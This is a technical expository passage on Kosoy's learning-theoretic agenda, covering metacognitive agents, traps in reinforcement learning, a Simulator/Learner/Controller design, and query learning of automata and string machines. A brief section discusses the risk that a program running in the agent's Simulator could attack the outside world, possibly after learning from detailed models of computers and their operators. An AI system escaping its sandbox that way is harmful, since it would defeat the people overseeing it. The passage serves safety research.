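One could object that metalaws need no new theory, because the core already treats the computer as part of its environment. Deleting the table of outputs from a metalaw, but keeping the queries and their results, leaves an ordinary law. The guaranteed values stay the same because reward depends only on the history. Appel and Kosoy's theorem therefore covers the game with the box. Each round counts as one episode, an action is a plan such as "run the program and copy its bit", and the agent soon learns that this plan yields 0.9.

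The objection works for this game because one simple plan is best in every round. It is less convincing when the agent has to combine many facts about programs. If an agent's state records whether each of ten one-bit programs has returned 0, returned 1 or not been run yet, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible states. The bound for robust Markov decision processes contains the cube of the number of states, so it is uninformative until the agent has played more than $10^{14}$ episodes. A better bound would have to rely on regularities among the programs, and the algorithm would have to find them within the core's limited computing time.

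Kosoy claims that metacognitive bounds don't easily reduce to ordinary ones when the core and envelope together count as the agent. Kosoy says a reduction is possible in principle using laws built from generalisations of credal sets because, by a very general theorem, such laws can express many kinds of requirement. But these laws would have a very peculiar form, which Kosoy thinks nobody could guess without starting from metacognitive agents.

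### Using a belief to learn faster

A metacognitive agent could also learn facts that speed up its later learning. In the example of the slow program P1 and its fast equivalent P2, the agent needed about 5,010 outputs to single out P2, which was 5,000 bits long. Suppose it later encounters other slow programs and learns that their fast equivalents always consist of 20 routines from a library of 1,024. Specifying one routine takes 10 bits, so specifying 20 takes 200. If the agent uses this fact, it needs only about 210 outputs for the next program, which at an hour each would take about nine days instead of about 209.

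Kosoy's definition of recursive metalearning requires the agent to benefit in this way. Each hypothesis $\Theta$ in the class comes with a prior over its refinements, the narrower hypotheses that could turn out to be true if $\Theta$ is true. In the example, $\Theta$ is the claim about the library, and the prior gives equal probability to every choice of 20 routines. The prior must have a symbolic representation, meaning a program that generates it.

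Since the agent has beliefs about programs, it can also have beliefs about this program. Kosoy constructs a "metahypothesis" that, in effect, the prior generated by the program is right, without specifying that prior. The construction is circular, because the program may generate different priors in different counterpossible worlds, and the metahypothesis is itself a belief about which of those worlds is actual. Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some credal set always satisfies the definition.

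An agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions. First, it must have a "good enough" regret bound for its hypothesis class, where the regret may depend on the complexity of the true hypothesis. Second, for every hypothesis in the class, the corresponding metahypothesis must also be in the class and must not be much more complex. Kosoy suggests that the metahypothesis's complexity could be limited to a polynomial in the complexity of the original hypothesis. The regret bound then applies to the metahypothesis too, so the agent learns to use the new prior as well as the original fact.

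The limit on complexity matters because a very complex metahypothesis could take more data to learn than it saves. A polynomial limit still allows fairly complex metahypotheses. If the claim about the library takes 100 bits and the limit is the square, the metahypothesis may take 10,000 bits. Learning it could then require about 10,000 outputs, while each new program saves 4,800, so the total savings would exceed the data used for learning only with the third program. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a good enough regret bound, and Kosoy hasn't presented an agent that satisfies the definition.

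### The state of the proofs

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published theorem or paper on metacognitive agents. Kosoy presented them in a talk in 2023 and has since written short notes on metalaws, recursive metalearning and an approach to traps. The notes contain definitions, algorithm sketches and an occasional proof step, such as the use of Kakutani's theorem, but no regret bound for any class of metalaws. The two papers Kosoy announced in 2025 are *Ambiguous Online Learning* and the one with Appel on decision-estimation theory. The funding proposal in which Kosoy planned to hire a third researcher for about a year received no money.

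Kosoy finds it encouraging that Appel and Kosoy's algorithm combines credal sets with a market much like a logical inductor's, since both theories grew out of work on logical uncertainty. But the bettors in their market bet only on what the agent will observe next, not on sentences about what programs output, as the traders in a logical inductor do. Kosoy thinks a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty still requires metacognition.

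## Can computing in advance protect an agent from irreversible mistakes?

Kosoy hopes that metacognitive agents can cope with some of the traps that most learning guarantees exclude. An agent that can't safely learn about a cliff edge by walking to it may still be able to compute in advance whether to go there.

### Why traps are hard

No agent can do well in both of two environments that have heaven and hell swapped, so a class that contains both has no regret bound. An alternative goal is the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the most on average under the agent's prior. This policy exists even when there are traps, but finding it can take too much computation.

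If there are no traps and the prior is a short list of small Markov decision processes, the agent can use posterior sampling, acting on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. The short post *computational complexity of rl with traps* explains that this method runs in polynomial time and eventually does about as well as the Bayes-optimal policy. *Entropic Regret I* also gives a regret bound for deterministic environments without traps. But if there is a trap, an agent using posterior sampling is almost certain to fall into it. Until the agent has tried the dangerous action, it may be unable to rule out that the action is good, and sooner or later it will draw a hypothesis that recommends the action.

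One question in the post was whether some other fast method could come close to the Bayes-optimal policy despite traps. According to a later addition, the problem is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic, so a fast method would also solve many problems that have no known fast method. Even approximate planning is hard if the error has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of hypotheses.

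A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. It has $n$ yes-or-no variables and 100 rules. Each rule gives desired values for three variables, and a list of values for all the variables satisfies the rule if it matches at least one of the three. Deciding whether any list satisfies all the rules is a standard NP-complete problem.

We can turn the puzzle into a planning problem by making one environment for each rule. The agent walks through $n$ rooms, one for each variable, and leaves each room by a "yes" door or a "no" door. If it gives any variable a value that satisfies the environment's rule, it goes straight to heaven. If it leaves the last room without satisfying the rule, it goes to hell. The agent considers all 100 rules equally likely. While walking, it learns only that it hasn't reached heaven yet, so its plan amounts to a single list of choices. Its probability of reaching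 heaven is the fraction of the rules that this list satisfies. Under the best plan, that probability is 100% if some list satisfies every rule, and at most 99% otherwise. An agent that could always find a plan less than one percentage point below the best could therefore solve the puzzle.

If the agent could leave hell and start again, two walks would be enough. A list that fails a rule has all three of that rule's variables wrong, so the opposite list succeeds.

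*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) uses a similar construction, with six small environments per rule, to study the average reward of one policy over many environments. It shows that guaranteeing an average reward any fixed amount above 7/8 is hard, even when an average of 1 is possible. In the puzzle, an agent that tosses a coin in every room has an expected reward of 7/8, since all three relevant coins come out wrong only one time in eight.

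Kosoy describes the result as applying to a small number of hypotheses, but "small" means at most polynomial in the size of the problem. With three deterministic hypotheses and 100 visible states, a planner has to consider at most 700 situations, each consisting of the current state and the set of hypotheses that are still possible. With 40 hypotheses and the same 100 states, there could be about $10^{14}$ situations.

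In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asked whether Bayes-optimal planning might be even harder than the problems in NP, which would make good approximations less likely. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer, for planning over a limited number of steps, in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. They point out that a random choice among deterministic environments is equivalent to one deterministic environment with a hidden starting state. Planning in such an environment is NP-complete, so it is no harder than the puzzle. If the environments involve chance, planning for the worst of them is PSPACE-complete even when the agent sees the whole state, and planning for the average is PSPACE-hard too.

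Kosoy also proposed looking for the best approximation that a fast algorithm can guarantee. For many other NP-hard problems, researchers have at least conjectured what that is.

### The argument for computing first

Kosoy argues for metacognitive agents on the grounds that facts about computations are safer to learn than facts about the world. An agent cannot learn some facts about the world without risking an irreversible mistake. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations. Each plan's average reward under the agent's prior is also a fact about computations, at least if a program can generate the prior. The agent can therefore approximate the Bayes-optimal plan by learning about programs before it does anything dangerous.

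The claim about the world holds in general but has exceptions. A swimmer can measure the depth of a pool with a pole before diving in, and some classes with traps are learnable because the agent can investigate every trap safely. But checking whether a given prior has this property is NP-hard.

The claim about programs holds only if the agent has time to run them. An agent on a sinking boat doesn't, because doing nothing while it computes is also fatal. Even an agent with plenty of time learns only the patterns that are in its hypothesis class and are revealed by the programs it can run.

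Planning is NP-hard even with these facts. In the puzzle, the agent can quickly count how many rules any one list satisfies, but there are $2^n$ lists. Unless P = NP, studying other puzzles can't give it a fast method that always works. It could still find a pattern in the puzzles it meets, for instance that the rules always come from the same kind of timetable. How close the agent gets to the best plan therefore depends on how much useful structure its problems have.

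Finally, the best plan under the prior can still end in disaster. If heaven is on the left with 90% probability, the best plan is to go left, which leads to hell one time in ten. More computation wouldn't help, because the prior doesn't contain the answer. Kosoy offers this argument as a solution only to the computational difficulty, not to the missing regret bound.

### A prior and a coarse description of it

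Kosoy has sketched a simplified model of how a metacognitive agent might deal with traps. The agent starts with a prior $\zeta$ that may be unlearnable but makes predictions that are cheap to compute. For a short list of environments $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, the probability of the next observation $o$ after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is

$$\zeta(o\mid h,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i(h)\,\mu_i(o\mid h,a),$$

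where $w_i(h)$ is the probability of environment $i$ given the history. Predicting one step is easy. Planning is hard because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

The agent treats each such prediction as a program that it can run and have beliefs about. Kosoy calls the agent's hypotheses about these programs metahypotheses, and they are coarse descriptions of what the prior predicts. A metahypothesis might be a small machine that reads the history, keeps track of a few states and gives a credal set of possible observations for each state.

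Suppose a robot delivers a parcel across a small grid every day. The shortest route follows the edge of a cliff and gives a reward of 1. Two other routes lead inland. One is dry and gives 0.8, the other is muddy and gives 0.5, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Each of the ten squares along the edge has a 4% chance of being loose. A robot that steps on a loose square falls and earns no more rewards.

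The probability that all ten squares are firm is $0.96^{10}$, or about 66%, so the edge route earns a long-run average of 0.66 a day. The robot does better inland, where it can earn 0.8 a day once it knows which route is dry. Posterior sampling would send it along the edge the first time it sampled a map without loose squares, and there is a 66% chance of that on the first day.

A metalearning algorithm first uses simulation to learn about the prior. It can send simulated robots over the edge any number of times, so it doesn't have to weigh the value of exploring against the risk. It finds that about a third of the robots that take the edge route fall, that robots that stay inland never fall, and that one of the inland routes always earns 0.8. The resulting metahypothesis needs only a few states to track whether the robot is inland and which route is dry. It does not specify what happens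 at the edge, so the worst-case value of going there is zero.

A metacontrol algorithm then plans with this metahypothesis in the real grid. It still has to explore, because the simulations can't show which route is dry in this world. The robot tries one inland route, finds out whether it is muddy, and takes the dry one from then on. At worst, it loses 0.3 on the first day. Kosoy suggests more generally that a metahypothesis could include a small machine that marks some actions as safe, with a guarantee that they cause no long-term loss. The agent could then explore these actions freely.

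The robot's prior covers only 2,048 maps, and its structure is so simple that one can find the best plan by hand. The model is meant for priors that are too complicated for this but still have a simple and useful description. Kosoy says only that an efficient metalearning algorithm "probably" exists for suitable metahypotheses.

A coarse description can also miss a better plan. If each edge square had only a 1% chance of being loose, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten were firm. The Bayes-optimal robot would then take the edge route, earning 0.9 a day on average but falling in a tenth of worlds. A robot whose only metahypothesis was about the inland routes would earn 0.8 and never fall.

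### Opportunistic guarantees

In a more realistic version, the agent keeps metalearning as it acts, simulating only futures that follow from what has already happened. Suppose the robot sees a herd of goats cross the whole edge, which lowers the chance of a loose square to 0.1%. In new simulations, the edge route earns 0.99, so the robot starts to use it.

Kosoy calls the guarantees for such an agent "opportunistic". If the agent's beliefs at any time admit a useful metahypothesis, the agent can exploit it from then on. Kosoy intends this to address the missing regret bound, in that the agent learns whatever it easily can about the world.

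The guarantee doesn't cover what happened before the opportunity arose, so the goats don't help a robot that has already fallen. The agent also may not look for goats or pay for a survey of the cliff unless some metahypothesis describes how the new information leads to more reward. The guarantee is also relative to the prior. If goats can cross loose squares that a heavy robot can't, a prior that ignores this will mislead the robot. Kosoy hasn't stated how quickly the agent must recognise an opportunity.

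In an earlier proposal, the expanding safety envelope, Kosoy assumed that the agent knows at least one safe action in every state it can reach safely. By exploring these actions, it may discover that others are safe, then explore those too. The agent is judged against the best policy that uses only actions it could discover to be safe this way. The robot would start inland and move closer to the edge only after establishing that the next square was firm. This provides a workable standard for environments with traps, but someone has to supply the first safe actions. With a rich prior, the agent can only approximately establish that a new action is safe.

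### Simulator, Learner and Controller

Kosoy has also described an agent that completely separates computing from acting. It belongs to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the agent considers itself a program that the universe may be running, possibly in several copies. The agent's hypotheses concern both what programs output and which programs the universe runs.

The agent has three modules. The Simulator is a computer that runs experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner chooses the experiments and studies the results. The Controller is a second computer and the only module connected to the outside world. During training, the Learner queries the Simulator and eventually writes a program for the Controller. During deployment, the Controller runs that program.

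The Learner receives no observations from outside during training, so its program has to cover whatever the Controller may see. For the parcel robot, the program might try an inland route, settle on the dry one, and switch to the edge if goats cross that route. In the two-level model, the robot could instead wait until it saw the goats to work out what they implied.

The Learner has to choose its experiments at random because an infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case its hypothesis allows. If it always tested a plan on the same 100 simulated worlds, the worst case would be that the plan works in those worlds and fails in all others. Random tests prevent this. A plan that fails in 5% of simulated worlds would pass 100 independent random tests with a probability of only $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%.

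Copies of the agent complicate this. If the universe contains a thousand copies that draw their tests independently, about six of them will approve the bad plan, and a single mistake might be enough to cause a large loss. Kosoy therefore uses a forgiving measure of loss. In simplified form, a Learner with policy $\mu$ receives the score

$$\tilde L(\mu)=\min_{\pi}\big(L(\pi)+d(\pi,\mu)\big),$$

where $L(\pi)$ is the worst-case expected loss of a policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. For one fixed set of program outputs, suppose $\pi$ draws tests as $\mu$ does but never draws a misleading set of 100. If $\pi$ has no loss, then $\mu$ scores at most 0.006, however many copies there are.

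The learning criterion requires that, for every hypothesis in the class, the agent's loss exceeds that of the best alternative policy by at most an amount that goes to zero as computing time grows. It applies separately to each length of the training phase, holding fixed what the agent would do with less training, so it doesn't need to handle traps in computing time, where an early choice of experiment could ruin all later ones.

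The allowed excess loss should depend on how complex a hypothesis is and how much computation the agent needs to test it. The criterion doesn't require the agent to learn anything about programs that never finish. A hypothesis that such a program finishes by a given time is false, and no amount of waiting is enough to test a hypothesis that it finishes eventually. Kosoy hasn't presented a Learner that meets the criterion.

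### When computing has side effects

The argument for computing first assumes that running programs is harmless. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a game in which running a program can destroy the reward. An agent can take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. To crack it, the agent must reverse a hash, which means finding an input that gives a particular output from a function designed to make this difficult. The computation generates a lot of heat, and the box destroys all the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. The reward in this "Heating Up" game therefore depends on the agent's computations as well as its actions. Soares uses the game to criticise theories in which agent and environment are separate and only exchange messages.

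Wyeth doesn't consider it a good example. He argues that a practical approximation of AIXI that controls which computations its hardware runs would learn how they affect the environment. If it doesn't control them, the game is somewhat unfair, but the agent could still predict from experience of similar situations that it will heat up.

Wyeth proposes a harder version, in which overheating makes the hardware carry out actions that the agent didn't choose. AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its own actions rather than predicting them. In a related example, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation can flip bits in its memory. AIXI would keep going back into the dangerous rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

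An agent can avoid this mistake by predicting its own actions as well as its observations, but it may then trust itself too little. Wyeth imagines an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island but isn't sure they will swim once they are in the water. The swimmer may never jump in, and so never find out that they would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that enough self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but has since marked the proof as broken.

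Wyeth's first reply applies well to a metacognitive agent, whose queries are actions. It can learn that a long query heats the room just as it learns that rain makes a path muddy. If there are many boxes, it loses a few prizes while learning this. But if the first long query melts the only computer, that query was a trap. Experimenting with programs is then no safer than experimenting with the world, unless the agent's prior already gives enough weight to this danger.

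For the agent with a Simulator, Kosoy leaves the side effects of the simulations out of the learning criterion, mainly because learning requires unlimited experiments, which are usually impossible if each one might cause harm. Kosoy also appeals to a principle of fairness from decision theory, that one should judge an agent by its decisions and not by how it reached them. The criterion does count the consequences of the program that the Controller runs. In Soares's game, the Learner could therefore compare a program that takes one prize with a program that reverses the hash and loses everything.

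Kosoy admits that the omission could be dangerous. If a simulation contains beings that can suffer, their suffering matters in itself, but the criterion ignores it. A program in the Simulator might also find a way to attack the world outside. Kosoy considers this fairly unlikely because nothing in the agent receives outside observations during training from which to learn how to attack. This argument is weaker if the Learner has a rich prior about the physical universe. Its simulations could then include detailed models of computers and the people who run them, and a program might learn from those.

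## What can be learned efficiently by asking queries?

In Kosoy's example, 5,010 outputs of the slow program P1 were enough to single out its fast equivalent P2, but the agent could not practically search all programs of 5,000 bits. Query learning, a branch of learning theory, studies when a learner that chooses its own questions can avoid such a search. Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced the field's clearest success, an algorithm for learning finite automata.

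### Learning an automaton from a teacher

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one letter at a time, moves to a state that depends on its current state and the letter, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can accept exactly the strings that contain an even number of a's. It starts in "even", switches states whenever it reads an a, and stays in the same state when it reads a b.

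The learner knows the alphabet but can't look inside the automaton. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define two kinds of question the learner can ask a teacher. In a membership query, the learner names a string, and the teacher answers whether the automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it accepts the same strings as the hidden one or returns a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree.

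Angluin's algorithm treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a difference between them. Suppose the hidden automaton accepts strings of a's and b's that have an even number of a's. The learner asks about the empty string (accepted), a (rejected) and b (accepted). Since the answers for a and the empty string differ, a must lead to a second state. The answer for b is the same as for the empty string, so the learner assumes that b leads back to the start. It then asks about aa (accepted) and ab (rejected), and concludes that from the second state, a leads back to the start and b leads to the same state. Every state now has a destination for every letter, so the learner proposes this automaton, and the teacher confirms it. This takes five membership queries and one equivalence query.

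If the hidden automaton accepts strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of three, the learner's first proposal is wrong. The automaton rejects both a and aa, so the learner assumes they lead to the same state and proposes an automaton that accepts only strings without any a's. The teacher might return the counterexample aaa. This shows that a and aa lead to different states, because adding an a to aa gives an accepted string, while adding an a to a gives a rejected one. The learner separates the two states and from then on also compares strings by whether they are accepted after an a is added. Its next proposal has three states and is correct.

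Every counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state, and it never separates strings that lead to the same state of the smallest correct automaton. If that automaton has $n$ states, the learner therefore needs at most $n$ equivalence queries. With an alphabet of $k$ letters and counterexamples of at most $m$ letters, the number of membership queries is at most

$$(k+1)\,\big(n+m(n-1)\big)\,n .$$

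To learn an automaton with $n$ states, given counterexamples of up to $m$ letters, the learner keeps a table whose rows are strings it has singled out, up to $n$ of its own and up to $m$ from each counterexample. It also adds a row for each of these strings followed by each letter of the alphabet. The columns are at most $n$ endings that it uses to tell the strings apart. For 100 states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 100 letters, filling the table takes at most three million queries, whereas there are $10^{400}$ ways to fill in the transition table of such an automaton. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) describes a later version of the algorithm in which the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the length of the longest counterexample.

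Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can learn, without queries, to predict automata from random labelled examples unless certain cryptographic problems such as factoring are easy.

Membership queries alone aren't enough to learn every automaton efficiently. An automaton that accepts only one string, like the twenty-bit password in Kosoy's terminal game, has just 22 states, but *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows that a learner may have to try all but one of the possible passwords. If the learner may propose an automaton that accepts nothing, a single equivalence query reveals the password, because it is the only possible counterexample, but the teacher must already know the password to answer.

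### Learning without a teacher

An agent connected to a computer can make a membership query by running a program. Suppose a program takes an hour per string and returns 1 whenever the number of a's is even. The agent doesn't know the rule, but it can infer the two-state automaton in five hours by running the program on the same five strings. It can't make an equivalence query, because no computer can compare the automaton with the program on infinitely many strings. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two situations in which the agent can get counterexamples another way.

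If the inputs that matter come from a known probability distribution, the agent can draw inputs at random and test its conjecture on them. Any input on which the conjecture fails is a counterexample. If the conjecture passes every test, the agent accepts it. Angluin works out how many tests this takes. A conjecture that is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes $q$ independent tests with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q\le e^{-\varepsilon q}$. The learner may make many conjectures, and each one is another opportunity for a bad automaton to pass by luck. So we allow the $i$-th conjecture a probability of $\delta/2^i$ of passing wrongly, since these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon q}=\delta/2^i$ gives

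$$q_i=\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+i\ln 2\Big).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the agent needs 106 tests for the first conjecture, 120 for the second, and 1,479 for the hundredth. With the slow program, the agent spends five hours finding the automaton and another 106 hours testing it. The agent can then be 99% confident that the automaton is wrong on less than 5% of inputs.

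This guarantee is useful only if the test distribution gives enough weight to the inputs that matter to the agent. Suppose the agent is learning a tide program and 2% of its test inputs describe storms. A conjecture that is right on calm days but wrong about every storm meets the 5% standard, so the agent could accept it and then sail in a storm. In the password example, the conjecture that no string works is wrong on only one input in a million, so it will almost certainly pass. It is accurate enough for classifying random strings but doesn't help anyone log in.

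In the other situation, the agent has to answer a series of questions about what programs output. It can answer each question with its current conjecture and then see whether it was right. Each mistake is a counterexample, so if an automaton with $n$ states describes the answers, the agent makes at most $n-1$ mistakes, however long the series is and whoever chooses the questions. The questions need not come from a probability distribution. Angluin credits the computer scientist Nick Littlestone with showing that, in certain circumstances, one can turn any algorithm that learns from equivalence queries into one that predicts, and the reverse.

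An agent can learn from its mistakes only if it can tolerate their consequences and find out the right answer. The answer can come from outside, as it does from the box in Kosoy's example, or from running the program afterwards. Random testing lets the agent make its mistakes in tests instead of when it acts, which suits an agent with plenty of computing time in a world where one wrong answer could be a trap. Kosoy also mentions a possible source of counterexamples for planning. If a plan based on a learned automaton does worse in simulation than the automaton predicted, the simulation might reveal an input on which the automaton is wrong.

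Both substitutes assume that some automaton describes the programs' outputs correctly. Kosoy's agent also needs hypotheses that describe some programs' outputs correctly and leave the outputs of others unspecified. Angluin's bound doesn't cover these partial hypotheses.

### Automata that read programs

A program usually nests smaller expressions inside larger ones, so one can draw it as a tree. A tree automaton works up from the leaves, giving each expression a state that depends only on the operation and the states of its parts. For example, two states are enough to work out whether an arithmetic expression is odd or even. In (3 + 5) × 7, the automaton labels all three numbers odd, then the sum even because it adds two odd numbers, and then the product even.

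An agent could learn these rules by running a few small expressions and then apply them to programs that it could never run, which is the kind of reasoning Demski had in mind. For example, suppose a program starts with 3 and squares the result a hundred times. The final number has about $2\times10^{30}$ bits, more than any computer could store, but the automaton needs only a hundred steps to show that the number is odd.

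*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests starting from existing versions of Angluin's algorithm for tree automata. Kosoy notes that research on learning automata is "infamous for its many impossibility results", but regards learning from the two kinds of query this algorithm uses as an exception. However, a hypothesis that is simple to describe can still require an automaton with an enormous number of states.

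Suppose a program reads text in an alphabet of 50 symbols and returns 1 if every symbol occurs an even number of times. Fifty two-state automata, one per symbol, can describe this program, with the rule that all of them must accept. A single automaton has to track all 50 symbols at once, so it needs $2^{50}$ states, about $10^{15}$. Angluin's algorithm needs at least one membership query per state, which would take nearly 36 years at a million queries a second. But a learner that already knows the program checks for even counts, and only has to find out which symbols it checks, can run the program on each of the 50 one-symbol texts and rule out the symbols for which it returns 1.

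Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, use the same kind of example to argue that the resources needed for learning shouldn't depend on the number of states. They reason that practical machine learning algorithms seem to work in environments far too complex to describe by listing their states, so these algorithms must be using some more compact structure.

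Kosoy proposes string machines as a language in which such hypotheses have short descriptions. The name comes from string diagrams, in which mathematicians draw boxes connected by lines. Each box in a string machine is a transducer, an automaton that produces output as it reads, and the lines carry the output of one transducer to the next. The program for 50 symbols becomes a diagram of 50 small boxes, so the diagram's size grows in proportion to the number of symbols instead of doubling with each one.

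The meta-vertex is a special box that runs a diagram another part of the machine has built. A machine with one such box can recognise palindromes, which no finite automaton can do for strings of every length. A transducer reads the input and, for each letter, adds a checker for that letter to the front of a chain. The meta-vertex then sends the original input through the chain. Each checker removes the first remaining letter if it matches the checker's letter, and reports an error otherwise. Since the checkers are in the reverse order of the input, the input passes only if it reads the same both ways.

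Without the meta-vertex, machines made of finite-state transducers can probably recognise only what ordinary automata can. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* states this as a conjecture and sketches a proof. If it holds, the only advantage of these machines is that their descriptions are shorter. With unlimited levels of machines that build machines, a string machine can simulate any computer, so the agent again faces programs that may never finish. A fixed limit on the number of levels prevents this.

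A computation with a short description can also be slow. If each of thirty transducers in a chain doubles the length of its input, ten letters become more than ten billion. Cataltepe and Kosoy prove that the work grows only polynomially with the chain's length if most of the transducers add a limited amount to the length of their input, and the number that multiply it, each by a limited factor, grows no faster than the logarithm of the chain's length. In a chain of thirty, that might mean five doublings, which turn ten letters into 320. These results concern how long a string machine takes to run. Kosoy lists learning one from queries as a direction for research.

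### Few queries can still mean too much computing

A learner with unlimited computing power would need a number of counterexamples that depends only on the length of the description. Angluin describes a method based on majority voting. The learner lists all the hypotheses that fit the answers so far and predicts, for each input, what most of them predict. A counterexample shows that the majority was wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the list. About $\log_2 N$ counterexamples are therefore enough for $N$ hypotheses. Since at most $2^{\ell}$ hypotheses have descriptions of $\ell$ bits, the learner needs at most $\ell$ counterexamples, or 50 for the 50-bit programs that might govern Kosoy's box. But it would have to run about $10^{15}$ programs before every answer, and Angluin calls a direct implementation infeasible for most domains.

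For some classes, the learner can find the majority vote of a huge number of hypotheses without listing them. Suppose a program looks at 20 yes-or-no facts about a boat and approves a voyage only if a set of safety rules all hold, each of the form "at least one of these two things is true". There are at most $41^2=1{,}681$ possible rules. The learner starts by assuming that all of them apply. Whenever the program approves a voyage that the learner would have rejected, the learner deletes the rules that this voyage breaks. Each mistake removes at least one rule, so there are at most 1,681 mistakes. Angluin shows that the remaining rules always give the same answer as the majority vote.

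Kosoy needs something similar for string machines, but there are two obstacles. The first is that Angluin's algorithm depends on each state of an automaton corresponding to a set of strings that behave identically whatever follows them, which lets the learner discover states by adding endings to strings and comparing the results. Fisman explains in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that learning algorithms typically rely on this correspondence, which makes them hard to extend to more compact representations. The second obstacle is a cryptographic result. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved that, if certain standard cryptographic problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict whether many small automata all accept a string, even with membership queries. The result doesn't apply to the example with 50 symbols, but only because the learner there knows so much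 about the form of the answer.

If descriptions can combine automata freely, no learning algorithm for string machines can be efficient for every short description. An efficient algorithm needs a restricted description language, and nobody has yet shown which restrictions keep the language both learnable and rich enough to describe interesting facts about programs.

### What if a computer could name the best hypothesis?

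Perhaps the agent should ask which of its hypotheses best fits all the data so far, rather than asking the computer to run a single program. Learning theorists call an imaginary device that answers such questions immediately an optimisation oracle.

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) studied how much an oracle like this would help. A player has $N$ advisers, which could be hypotheses or strategies. In each round the player follows one of them, then an opponent reveals how much each adviser would have lost. The player wants an average loss close to that of the best adviser in hindsight. A standard method gives every adviser a weight and lowers the weights of those that do badly. The number of rounds it needs grows only with $\log N$, but updating the weights takes time proportional to $N$ in every round.

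With the oracle, the total time falls from about $N/\varepsilon^2$ to about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average regret the player will accept. Hazan and Koren's algorithm concentrates on leaders, the advisers who have had the best record at some point. If there are at most $\sqrt N$ leaders, the player can track them all. If there are more, the player also picks about $\sqrt N$ advisers at random, and this sample probably includes one of the last $\sqrt N$ to lead. The player can do about as well as that adviser until its final round in the lead, after which few enough leaders remain to track.

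Hazan and Koren also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. For $2^{50}$ advisers, $\sqrt N$ is still about 34 million. The proof uses a search problem that resembles climbing a hill in fog. The oracle's answers are always correct, but each can be just one step higher than the places the player has already asked about, and the top may be about $\sqrt N$ steps away.

The same oracle is far more useful if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The player then needs a number of examples proportional to $\log N$, about 50 times a constant in this case, and one oracle call to find the hypothesis that fits them best. Hazan and Koren describe this as an exponential gap and cite a similar, earlier result by Avrim Blum. Under cryptographic assumptions, Blum found a class that a learner can learn quickly from random examples, but not if it must limit its mistakes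 on an arbitrary series of questions. An agent that can test its conjectures on random programs may therefore have a much easier task than one that must answer questions about an arbitrary series of programs. This matters for Kosoy's approach because infra-Bayesian guarantees must hold in the worst case that a hypothesis allows.

The lower bound applies to advisers who have nothing in common. Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, identified structure that makes the problem much easier. Always following the adviser with the best record so far is a bad strategy, because an opponent can make each new leader do badly in the next round. Their algorithm adds invented rounds with random weights to the real history, then asks the oracle for the best choice on the combined record. This randomness makes a single new round unlikely to change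 the player's choice.

A short invented history is enough if there are $K$ possible rounds that tell all the choices apart, meaning that any two choices earn different rewards in at least one of them. The total regret after $T$ rounds is then of order

$$\frac{K\sqrt T}{d},$$

where $d$ is the smallest difference between two distinct rewards in these $K$ rounds. Suppose each of $2^{50}$ choices consists of 50 yes-or-no settings, and for each setting there is a possible round that pays 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Ignoring constants, the player can reach an average regret of 0.1 after about 250,000 rounds. Hazan and Koren's general algorithm would need more than three billion. Dudík and colleagues applied their method to sellers who adjust the minimum prices in auctions after seeing earlier bids. *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which a variant of the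 method has a regret bound that depends on the loss of the best choice instead of the number of rounds, which is a large improvement when some choice almost never loses.

In these problems the player finds out how every choice would have done. A reinforcement learner sees only the consequences of its own actions, so it has to reach a situation before it can learn from it. In 2024 Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that there are environments with a small number of hidden states in which no efficient algorithm can find a good policy, even with an oracle that solves the corresponding prediction problem. An agent with perfect help in fitting its data could therefore still be unable to work out, in a reasonable time, how to explore.

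### An oracle is not a computer

Hazan and Koren define their oracle as a procedure that answers any question in constant time, whereas a real computer needs as long as the program takes to run. To find out which 50-bit program best fits the answers of Kosoy's box, the agent has no general method except to run them all. Treating the oracle's answer as a constant-time step leaves out that work, so we can infer little about the agent's total computing time from a bound that relies on the oracle until someone supplies an algorithm to replace it.

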